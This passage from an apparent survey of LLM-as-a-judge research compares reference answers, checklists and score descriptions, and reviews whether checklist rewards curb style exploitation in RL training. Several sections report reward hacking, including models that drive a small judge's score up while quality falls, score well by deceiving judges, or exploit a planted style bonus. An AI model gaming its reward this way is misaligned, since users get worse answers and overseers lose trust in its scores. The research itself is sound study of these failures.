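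Lee and colleagues tested different prompts only on GPT-4o, so those results are also weaker evidence than they seem. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. A drop that large puts accuracy well below 50%, so GPT-4o must sometimes have accepted the original answer even though it contradicted the reference.

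The evidence therefore supports only the claim that many models from 2024 and 2025 ignored references that contradicted their own answers, while at least one model from 2025 almost never did. The problem may still matter in training, where developers often use small, cheap judges because they need so many scores.

A judge also shouldn't necessarily follow every reference. In the swap tests the references were false, so a judge that rejected them was factually correct. Following a reference helps when it contains information the judge lacks, such as a recent fact, but does harm when the reference is wrong.

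### References that the judge writes itself

A judge can use its own solution as the reference, as in Zheng and colleagues' original method. This is inexpensive and needs no expert, but the reference contains nothing the judge couldn't have produced itself.

Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, examined what happens when the judge's solution is wrong. They corrected by hand the reference answers published with Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, many of which were incorrect. They added 160 business and finance questions with expert-written answers, then collected 1,200 human verdicts on whether models had answered correctly. They also separated the questions each judge could answer from those it could not.

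The table shows how well two of the judges agreed with people on which of two answers was more correct. The measure is Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Reference written by the judge | Reference written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
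| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

A self-written reference improved a judge's agreement with people on questions the judge could already answer, but reduced it on the hard questions, which the judge couldn't answer. For GPT-4o, agreement on the hard questions fell from 0.30 to 0.16. A human-written reference helped on both kinds of question, and by far the most on the hard ones. With human-written references, even the small Qwen model agreed with people more closely on its hard questions than GPT-4o did on its own without a reference. The two sets of hard questions differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a good reference can improve agreement more than a better judge can.

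The experiment somewhat favours human-written references. The annotators who provided the verdicts saw the same references and were told to treat them as correct when grading. A judge that sees the reference therefore agrees with the annotators partly because it is using the same answer key.

A reference's correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it. When Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o references that people had verified as correct, most of the advantage of human-written references disappeared. Wrong references led judges to reject correct answers, and sometimes did more damage than references for unrelated questions. A judge can easily disregard an unrelated reference but is more likely to trust one with a subtle mistake.

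GPT-4o sometimes noticed such mistakes. One reference had swapped the definitions of annuities, which pay a regular income, and individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted a correct answer that contradicted the reference. Lee and colleagues count the same behaviour as a failure in their tests.

A self-written reference also makes a judge more lenient towards its own answers. On average, every judge in the experiment accepted its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was especially large when the judge wrote its own reference or had none, and human-written references reduced it. This matters when a model judges its own outputs during training, because its answer and its reference can contain the same mistake.

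*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary step-by-step judging with judging against reference answers the judge wrote itself, across 11 models. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, self-written references did better once the judge could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Below that threshold, a judge will often reject a right answer because it doesn't match its own wrong one. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between datasets.

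Ordinary judging has the opposite fault of being too lenient. Across the main datasets in that study, every judge accepted more answers than were correct, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points. Writing its own answer first might make a judge stricter, because it can compare a confident mistake with that answer. In Shi and colleagues' broader tests, however, the average benefit was small. Self-written references raised the average for the 11 open judges from 72.3% to 73.3%, and GPT-4o scored 87.6% with RefEval and its own references, compared with 86.9% with the plain prompt.

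A judge may also form its own reference answer without being asked. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge factual answers without any supporting text. It flagged 20% of the correct ones when given the answer alone and 54% when also given the question. They suspect that the question prompted the judge to generate its own answer and mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the only cause.

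### High accuracy without resistance to optimization

If a judge is inaccurate on fixed answers, that is a clear warning against optimizing for its choices. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its choices without a reference were only loosely related to correctness. Optimizing for those choices would do little to make answers correct and would strongly favor convincing ones. A correct reference removes much of this problem.

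High accuracy on these tests barely distinguishes a judge that checks substance from one that measures resemblance to the reference. RefMatch, which judges only similarity to the reference, scored 77.7% on the five datasets, and RefEval, which judges quality, scored 79.1%. On the adversarial pairs they were less than a point apart. Similarity to a good reference worked nearly as well only because nobody had written the answers being judged to resemble the reference. The difference between the two judges would matter much more if a model were optimized against their scores.

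The adversarial pairs test biases that judges had before they were given references, because the wrong answers appeal through tone and formatting. They show that a reference can reduce these biases in Wang and colleagues' term $B$, but they don't measure any biases that the reference introduces. Measuring those would require wrong answers that imitate the reference, such as advice on warfarin that copies the reference's structure and warnings but recommends the wrong painkiller.

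An optimizer could learn to match the style of the reference answers without seeing them. If one model writes all the references, they will share its habits of wording, length and organization. An answer with the same habits will look more similar to almost any reference in the set, including references for questions the optimizer has never seen. Training could exploit this systematic error even if it rarely changes a verdict on ordinary answers.

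An accuracy figure also combines two kinds of mistake that affect training differently. When a judge accepts bad answers, the model can learn to produce them. When it rejects good content because the reference omits it, the model learns to imitate the reference and leave out true and useful material. On Kumar and colleagues' news summaries, giving the judge a reference along with the article raised the share of faulty sentences it caught from 84% to 93%, but also raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. A model trained against that judge might make fewer false statements simply because it says less beyond what the reference contains.

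## How checklists and described score levels change a judge's accuracy

A judge with a reference answer still has to decide which departures from it matter. Checklists and scale descriptions specify some of these in advance, so they should help on open-ended tasks, where many departures are harmless. When judges are tested on answers that people have already graded, the benefit varies with the task, the judge and how the criteria are written.

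### Choosing between two answers and rating one

Furuhashi and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways. The baseline prompt asked for precise yes-or-no questions about the task's essential requirements. Of its four variants, one halved the number of questions, another raised it by half, a third had GPT-4o write the questions with likely answers in mind, and a fourth had it criticize and revise its checklist. The sixth method used the prompt from Cook and colleagues' TICK.

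Eight judges (GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) then used the checklists on two tasks. They picked the better answer in 885 pairs, some designed to mislead language models, and rated 250 single answers from 1 to 5. Each judge graded everything ten times. Furuhashi and colleagues took the majority vote for each pair and compared the judge's average rating for each single answer with the average from three experts.

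On the pairs, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, although the smaller models gained only slightly from having one. The other two, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, each did worst with one of the checklist types.

Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using checklists only where a judge seemed unsure. The judge first voted ten times without a checklist and received one only if its votes were split enough. Across eight judges and six kinds of checklist, this selective use significantly improved accuracy on the pairs in 20 of the 48 combinations. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B improved with every kind of checklist, two other judges improved with some, and the remaining four improved with none, so the choice of judge seems to matter more here than how the checklist was written.

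Using checklists selectively made no significant difference on the ratings in any of the 48 combinations. This is fairly weak evidence against checklists, because the experts' ratings used as the target were noisy. They correlated with one another at only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones, whereas annotators of the pairs agreed more than 90% of the time.

The checklists themselves may also be part of the problem. Furuhashi and colleagues took checklists that had moved Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts away from the human ones and removed their items one at a time. About 40% of the items did some harm, usually very little. The researchers read the most harmful items and judged more than 85% of them perfectly usable. They blame inconsistent human ratings, but a valid criterion can also distort a score by counting for too much. For example, one task was to name the programming language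 of a single line of code. The checklist's two items were whether the answer recognized the printf function as characteristic of C and whether it recognized the syntax of the condition as typical of C-style languages. The human rating was 5. Qwen2.5-7B also gave a 5 without the checklist, but a lower score with it. An answer that just said "C" would have satisfied the user but met neither criterion. A model trained on such a checklist would learn to add explanations that users didn't request.

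In this experiment the judge marked each item and then gave the overall verdict itself, so the results don't test the bound on gains from style.

Badly worded criteria cause larger errors. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five language models apply a 21-item checklist to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress that experts had already graded. The items covered how well a paper reported a type of statistical model. On one item, the models agreed with the experts only about 10% of the time. Coin flips would have agreed about half the time, so the models must have consistently read that item differently from the experts, and an optimizer can learn this kind of systematic error.

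Items that were ambiguous or depended on the answer to another question produced the most disagreement. Agreement improved after Van der Kuil and colleagues rewrote these items to use observable criteria, split up double questions and removed "if so" follow-ups.

### What an answer says and what it leaves out

A judge can also make its own checklist by splitting a text into separate claims, and the choice of text matters a great deal. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had them label the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

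One question was when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch. The candidate gave only the 1923 date. The two ways of splitting work out roughly as follows, with the verdicts that Claude Opus 4.6 returned:

| Text that the judge splits | Claims on its list | Result of the check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
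| Candidate | Construction started on 28 July 1923 | in the reference | supported |
| Reference | Construction started on 28 July 1923 | in the candidate | partially supported |
| | Construction of the arch began on 26 October 1928 | missing from the candidate | |

When the judge splits the candidate, the 1928 date never gets onto the list. Checking the listed claims more carefully can't reveal it.

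Zhang compared both methods with a prompt that combined them and with a holistic prompt. The holistic prompt included correctness and completeness among its standards and told the judge not to split anything. The table shows accuracy on 400 candidate answers to questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts. Half of the candidate answers were complete, and the rest covered only some of the parts.

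| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Holistic | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

Splitting the candidate answer was 7 to 16 points less accurate than the holistic prompt, and splitting the reference answer was 12 to 21 points more accurate. Nearly all the errors were on the incomplete answers. Gemini Flash Lite recognized 12.5% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate and 74.5% when it split the reference.

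Splitting the candidate still did worse than holistic judging after Zhang corrected an apparent unfairness in the splitting prompt, which hadn't mentioned completeness. When Zhang added it in a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 78%, against 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt.

On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the candidate answer into claims did at least as well as the holistic prompt for every judge. This method can find the contradictions because they are in the candidate's own claims.

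Splitting the reference helps a lot on ASQA partly because of how Zhang made the labels. The incomplete answers contain the first half of the dataset's list of short answers, so a judge that checks for each part of the reference almost repeats the labelling procedure. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand under a looser standard, closer to whether the answer was correct. One gave 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment. Zhang counted it as supported, although the reference also covered the amendment's passage by Congress, which the question hadn't asked about.

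The order reversed under these labels. Depending on the judge, splitting the candidate got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, the holistic prompt got 52 or 53, and splitting the reference got 50 to 52. The differences are tiny and one person did the labelling, so this is weak evidence that splitting the candidate is better. But the reversal shows that a method can look best just because the test defines a good answer the same way the method does.

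The same weakness appeared when language models wrote free-form answers to 50 ASQA questions. Judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers as complete. Some of those answers probably omitted part of the reference, but it isn't obvious that a user would have missed that part.

A model optimized against the judge could exploit each method in a different way. If the judge checks only the candidate's claims, the model can raise its score by leaving out anything it is unsure of. If the judge checks only whether the candidate covers the reference, the model loses no points for adding false claims, like the one about aspirin in the warfarin example.

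### Consistent judges can share a bad standard

Checklists can make judges agree much more closely. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collected 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions, which have no answer key. When judges scored answers on a few general dimensions, the Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.35, where 1 means they rank the answers identically. The correlation rose to 0.82 when, for each question, all the judges used the same checklist, which a model had written in advance.

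Each checklist has five to eight weighted criteria. For example, one question is whether treatments that target the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer has to mention a particular mechanism, acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid claiming that one is proven to work.

The higher correlation is good evidence of consistency but weak evidence of validity, meaning whether the scores track the quality of the answers. Two judges that scored answers by counting headings would agree perfectly. Jeong left the comparison with human experts to later work, but it would be useful because the way the criteria were drafted may have introduced errors. The model that drafted them had a model-written answer as context, and language-model judges estimated that about 74% of the citations in those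 answers did not support the claims attached to them. Jeong therefore never used these answers as a scoring target, but if one of their errors still got into a criterion, every judge would apply it and the correlation would stay high.

Another part of *OpenBioRQ* shows that judges can agree with each other much more than they agree with people. Two language models judged, without a checklist, whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them. Their agreement with each other was 0.755 on Cohen's kappa, but agreement with people in a small spot check was only 0.29 and 0.51. The people weren't experts, so they may have made some of the mistakes.

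Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of a judging prompt and had two judges score each answer five times. The full prompt followed the Prometheus format, with a general criterion, level descriptions and a full-mark reference answer. The first two columns of the table show how well the average score correlated with human scores. The others show how consistent the five scores were, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means identical scores.

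| Prompt | GPT-4o, correlation with people | Llama 3.1-70B, correlation with people | GPT-4o, consistency | Llama 3.1-70B, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.666 | 0.641 | 0.908 | 0.806 |
| No reference answer | 0.638 | 0.581 | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| No criterion or level descriptions | 0.591 | 0.555 | 0.909 | 0.807 |
| None of these | 0.487 | 0.346 | 0.896 | 0.758 |

Removing the criterion and level descriptions made both judges clearly less accurate but left their consistency unchanged. A developer who checked only whether repeated scores matched would have missed the drop in accuracy.

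The two kinds of anchor also partly make up for each other. Removing just one lowered GPT-4o's correlation by 0.028 or 0.075, depending on which, but removing both lowered it by 0.179, well over the sum. Asking the judge to reason before scoring also partly made up for missing anchors. It raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.422 to 0.487 without anchors but made no real difference with the full prompt.

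### Whether the middle levels matter

Yamauchi and colleagues removed the general criterion and the level descriptions together, so the drop from 0.666 to 0.591 doesn't show what the descriptions alone contribute. In a follow-up test, they kept the general criterion and deleted only some of the descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, and perhaps slightly better.

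Describing every level did not beat describing only the extremes, at least for two 2024 models on one benchmark. Presumably a model that is told what a 1 and a 5 look like can infer the levels in between. The middle descriptions may also be hard to write well. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, found that some criteria were difficult even for experts to score on five levels, and used yes-or-no scales for those. For the other criteria it described every level, mainly so that people could tell what a score meant, but it noted that some studies had found closer agreement between model judges and people when the judges got no descriptions.

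Task-specific detail does seem to help. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) tested Llama 4 on student essays and replaced the detailed scoring guide for each essay task with a generic one. On one task, agreement with human graders fell from 0.638 to 0.561, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A scoring guide contains more than level descriptions, though, so this result has the same ambiguity as the first test by Yamauchi and colleagues.

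Detailed prompts can also change a judge's behaviour without changing its accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while design choices rarely affected accuracy. Two prompts with similar accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how many wrong answers the judge marks as correct.

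### Reordering and renumbering the levels

Changing the order or labels of the score descriptions can change a judge's scores, which wouldn't happen if the judge were really matching answers to descriptions. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five judges and a prompt adapted from Prometheus 2. Listing the levels from 5 down to 1, or in random order, changed between 19% and 46% of the scores, depending on the judge and dataset, though most changed by only one point. Replacing the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals had effects of a similar size.

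Accuracy changed much less than the individual scores did. For GPT-4o, listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed 24% of the scores on one benchmark, but the rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.567 to 0.584.

Some of these changes are probably noise. Li and colleagues set the judges to give their most likely output, but scores still vary between runs with that setting. When Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts twice with it in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, judges changed between 2% and 36% of their scores.

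Kim and colleagues then kept every description but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the new scores back to the original scale and compared them with the original scores. GPT-4o-mini gave a summary the same score 90% of the time when the prompt was repeated, but only 65% of the time when the numbers were reversed. GPT-5.4 was much steadier, falling from 86% to 82%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the numbers caused more disagreement than repeating the prompt in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs.

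For six of the seven judges, the effect on summaries was smallest when the criterion was consistency with the source article. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges stick to a criterion better when they can check it against a text. There are exceptions to this pattern, such as safety ratings, which were among the most affected.

Passing this test wouldn't show that a judge uses the level descriptions, because it could take from the list only that 1 is now the best score and rate the answer by its own standards.

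Judges also favour certain positions in the list of score descriptions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the same five descriptions in ten orders, arranged so that each score appeared in each position equally often. A judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias.

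Reordering the levels also changed which answer ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. A developer using best-of-n selection would have kept a different answer in those cases, though many of the choices were presumably close.

Averaging scores over several versions of the prompt is a simple remedy. Xu and colleagues found that, for judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from averaging over ten. Kim and colleagues found that averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by at most 0.04. Some of these gains may come from averaging itself, rather than from varying the prompt. Yamauchi and colleagues kept the prompt the same and found that GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.635 for the single most likely score to 0.666 for the average of five sampled scores.

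A model in training cannot exploit these biases as directly as it can a judge's preference for headings, because the developer sets the order and numbering of the levels and nothing the model writes will change them. GRPO also subtracts any bias that raises every score in a group by the same amount. The results are more worrying as a sign that the descriptions only loosely determine the score. If swapping labels can move an answer from a 3 to a 4, a more confident tone may also be able to.

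### Scored example answers

Developers can also show the judge an example answer with its score. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write examples for each score from 1 to 4, and used the benchmarks' reference answers as examples of a 5. They then showed each judge one example at a time. When the example had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give other answers a similar score.

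Adding the full-mark example changed 35% to 49% of the scores, usually more than reordering did, yet it gave the best or nearly the best agreement with people. This suggests that a large change in scores is not necessarily a fault.

Several examples may work better than a single low-scoring one, because a judge seems to treat one mediocre example as a default, while a set can show it the range of the scale. In the essay test, removing three scored examples lowered Llama 4's agreement with human graders from 0.663 to 0.503 on one task.

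None of these studies optimized answers against the same judge with and without level descriptions. The closest is *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), in which judges picked the best of several answers using a checklist and a 0-to-100 scale with descriptions for some scores. A 90, for example, meant nearly complete and correct with only minor deficiencies. A separate grader then marked answers criterion by criterion. The same setup could test whether a judge picks worse answers when it has the same checklist but no score descriptions.

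## Whether checklists stop style from being rewarded in training

Several groups have compared models trained with and without checklists. In most of these comparisons, the models trained with checklists did better, but few of the groups measured style directly, and a better final score doesn't show that training stopped rewarding style.

### Checklist rewards compared with overall ratings

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o-mini judged 16 answers to each question. Stronger models wrote a checklist for each question from a reference answer. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours, the checklist required the right formula, a recommendation of about 150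 mEq, and a reason for giving only part of the calculated dose at first.

They tried two ways of turning a checklist into a score. In one, the judge marked each criterion and a program added up the weights. In the other, the judge read the checklist and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did best overall. Compared with a judge that gave 1-to-10 ratings without any anchor, it improved the trained model's results in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

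A smaller experiment separates the effect of the checklist from the effect of the reference answer it was based on. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on another 1,000. The judge gave one overall rating during training in every row of the table.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No anchor | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
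| Checklist that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Checklist that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Checklist that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The best checklist added 12 points, but a reference answer alone added 7.8. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest checklist as significantly better than the reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points, which is too small to support that claim with 1,000 conversations. The checklist seems to have helped most when it restated the reference's content in a more usable form.

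GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the test shares the training judge's errors. A model that had learned what GPT-4o-mini accepts as meeting a criterion would benefit from the same leniency on HealthBench, which also uses criteria. A model trained on overall ratings had less chance to learn this. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids the problem because the chosen option is right or wrong however the answer is written. The gain there is more trustworthy, but it is much smaller, and the test doesn't involve judging open-ended writing.

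The limit on how much an answer can gain from style can't explain this result, because the judge in the winning method gave one overall rating. More likely, the checklist gave a fairly weak judge a description of what a good answer should contain, so the rating depended less on taste. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that one overall score from a checklist worked better than a sum of verdicts in medicine and dialogue. In science, switching to an overall score recovered little of what training on the sum had lost.

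The benefit also varied between judges. When Qwen-7B judged the training answers, a checklist raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With Qwen-14B it raised the score only from 24.9% to 25.0%, and with Qwen-32B from 25.4% to 26.2%. The gain was largest with the weakest judge, which fits the idea that a checklist supplies missing knowledge, but the differences between the other judges are small enough to be partly chance.

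Criteria that describe faults had no visible effect, as models trained with and without them both scored 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the language model writing the criteria struggles to predict which mistakes matter. Their instructions may have contributed, because the model had to begin each such criterion with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A criterion that penalizes an answer for not mentioning something only requires the answer to include it, and gives the model being trained no reason to leave out padding or praise.

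### Checklists for everyday instructions

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, because its two judges differed in little except the checklist. Qwen2.5-72B wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from real users. It drew the criteria from smaller models' answers of varying quality, by listing the ways an answer could fail.

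The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B scored each answer 25 times on every criterion, from 0 to 100, and Viswanathan and colleagues averaged the scores. When a program could check a criterion exactly, such as whether a sentence contains the word "dense", they included the program's result in the average. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion and trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

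For comparison, the same judge scored the answers with a nearly identical prompt without the checklist. Another comparison used Skywork, a reward model (a model trained on examples of preferred answers to output a score directly).

| Test | Before training | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
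| FollowBench, all requirements met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 44.4 | 48.4 | 50.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.1 | 41.5 |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give it general requests and compare its answers with another model's. IFEval uses programs to check answers. The other four tests rely mainly on language-model judges, usually GPT-4 models, so those judges probably came from a different model family than the training judge.

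Training with the checklist beat training without it on every row. Without the checklist, the judge made the model worse on most rows. Skywork, the reward model, did better than the checklist on both general tests, despite the paper's title.

On Arena-Hard, the checklist's advantage over the same judge without one was 3.6 points before adjusting for length and formatting and 4.0 after, so length and formatting don't explain the advantage. On AlpacaEval, correcting for length reduced the advantage from 7.4 points to 3.7, which suggests that the checklist also led the model to write longer answers.

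FollowBench scores also improved more on content than on style. Scores on content requirements, such as considering inflation in an answer about interest rates, rose from 60.0% to 66.4%. Scores on style requirements rose from 87.3% to 90.7%, though they had less room to improve.

In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a short greeting. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of several languages. With a checklist of two criteria, that the text is in Spanish and that it translates the greeting accurately and completely, the judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0. The program check gave both answers full marks.

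Viswanathan and colleagues did see some exploitation in early runs, where their models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They therefore added one criterion to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. It asked whether the answer addressed the request directly, left out unnecessary material and matched the tone the situation called for. Their final results come from checklists with this addition, so they give little evidence of how a list of task requirements would have done alone.

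Their training method also gave the model little chance to exploit the judge's errors. The judge scored answers that the model had written before training, and with only two answers per instruction, a rare error would seldom decide which one won. GRPO keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes, so a trick that earns a high score once can become more common. Results also depended on the starting model. For a base model without earlier instruction training, checklist training scored 51.7% on FollowBench, compared with 55.8% for imitating existing chats.

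Accuracy on fixed answers predicted these results poorly. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer can pick the better of two existing answers, checklist scores reached 80.7% accuracy and Skywork reached 89.9%. Yet training with the checklist scores improved instruction following more than training with Skywork did.

### What happened to answer length

Length is the easiest style feature to measure, and training with checklist rewards has made answers longer in some cases and shorter in others. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), answers to health questions averaged 683 tokens (words or parts of words) before training. The average fell to 601 after training on a few fixed, general criteria, to 425 with human-written checklists, and to 364 with the paper's own checklists.

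*Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on four-fifths of a set of 402 complex instructions and held back the rest for testing. Each instruction had an average of about seven expert-written criteria. After training, the model's answers to the held-back instructions were a third shorter, down from 1,097 tokens to 733. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about content and facts. This suggests that a model first learns to earn the easiest points, even when every point is legitimate. The gains in style and format aren't necessarily exploitation, because users may have asked for a certain format.

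Mahmoud and colleagues saw the opposite. On one dataset, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as they met more criteria that required something to be present. Having a checklist therefore doesn't determine whether answers get longer. The content of the criteria and the initial length of the answers probably matter more.

Shorter answers aren't necessarily better, and *Health-SCORE* itself warns that they don't rule out other shortcuts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a variant of checklist training that produced 42% shorter answers, but they were no more appropriate to the request than the long ones.

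### A more accurate judge that still failed

Testing directly whether checklists prevent exploitation requires a stronger judge to score answers throughout training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as this judge and treated its scores as the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 existing answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. They then trained three other models against these small judges with GRPO, and used gpt-oss-120b to score the three models' answers to 1,000 new instructions during training.

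Without checklists, training against any small judge that scored answers without reasoning first produced a widening gap between that judge's scores and those from gpt-oss-120b, which *Rubric Dropout* treats as the sign of exploitation. Most of the trained models eventually got close to 9 out of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths that Liu and colleagues tried.

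gpt-oss-120b then wrote a checklist for each instruction. The 14-billion-parameter judge was given this checklist both during its fine-tuning and while the other models trained against the judge. The table shows how closely the judge's scores agreed with those of gpt-oss-120b on existing answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha times 100.

| Judge | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
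| Qwen3-14B, original | 41.73 | 60.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 87.82 | 89.72 |

The checklist made the judge more accurate in both cases but didn't prevent exploitation. The trained models again got high scores from the training judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. Training with a reasoning judge that had almost the same agreement, 89.34, produced models that gpt-oss-120b rated highly, but they scored well by deceiving both judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a judge's agreement on existing answers was a poor predictor of what training with it would produce.

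This is the clearest evidence against relying on checklists, but the study's design limits what we can conclude from it. The judge received the checklist with instructions to follow its criteria, and had to give a single score from 0 to 9 with no explanation. Because it gave no separate verdicts for a program to add up, style could still affect the whole score.

The reward was also more sensitive than a whole number. Liu and colleagues used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gave each one:

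$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\, p(x).$$

A judge that puts 70% probability on a score of 7 and 30% on an 8 gives a reward of 7.3. If a more confident tone shifts another 5% from the 7 to the 8, the reward becomes 7.35. The judge's most likely score hasn't changed, but GRPO can magnify the difference when the other answers in the group are about equally good. Most such shifts wouldn't change the reward if the judge gave separate true-or-false verdicts instead.

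The fine-tuned judge may also have gained little from the checklist. Fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b's scores had already taught it most of that model's standards, and the checklist added only 1.9 points of agreement. It added 19.2 points for the original judge, but Liu and colleagues didn't train models against that version. A checklist might protect a judge more when the judge depends on it more. But a judge that depends on a checklist because it lacks knowledge may also be easier to fool about whether an answer meets a criterion.

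### A planted style preference

To study planted biases one at a time, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer against a checklist, and a second copy of the same model looked for one style feature. The reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\, b,$$

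where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the checklist score, roughly from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a tone of friendly blessings, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. Each had one run on each set of tasks, which makes eight settings.

Wang and colleagues defined exploitation as starting when roughly a fifth of all answers received the bonus and the feature had also become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The definition doesn't require quality to fall, but in the runs with exploitation the checklist score levelled off or declined while the total kept rising. To test the checklist score, two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

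The models exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | tone | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
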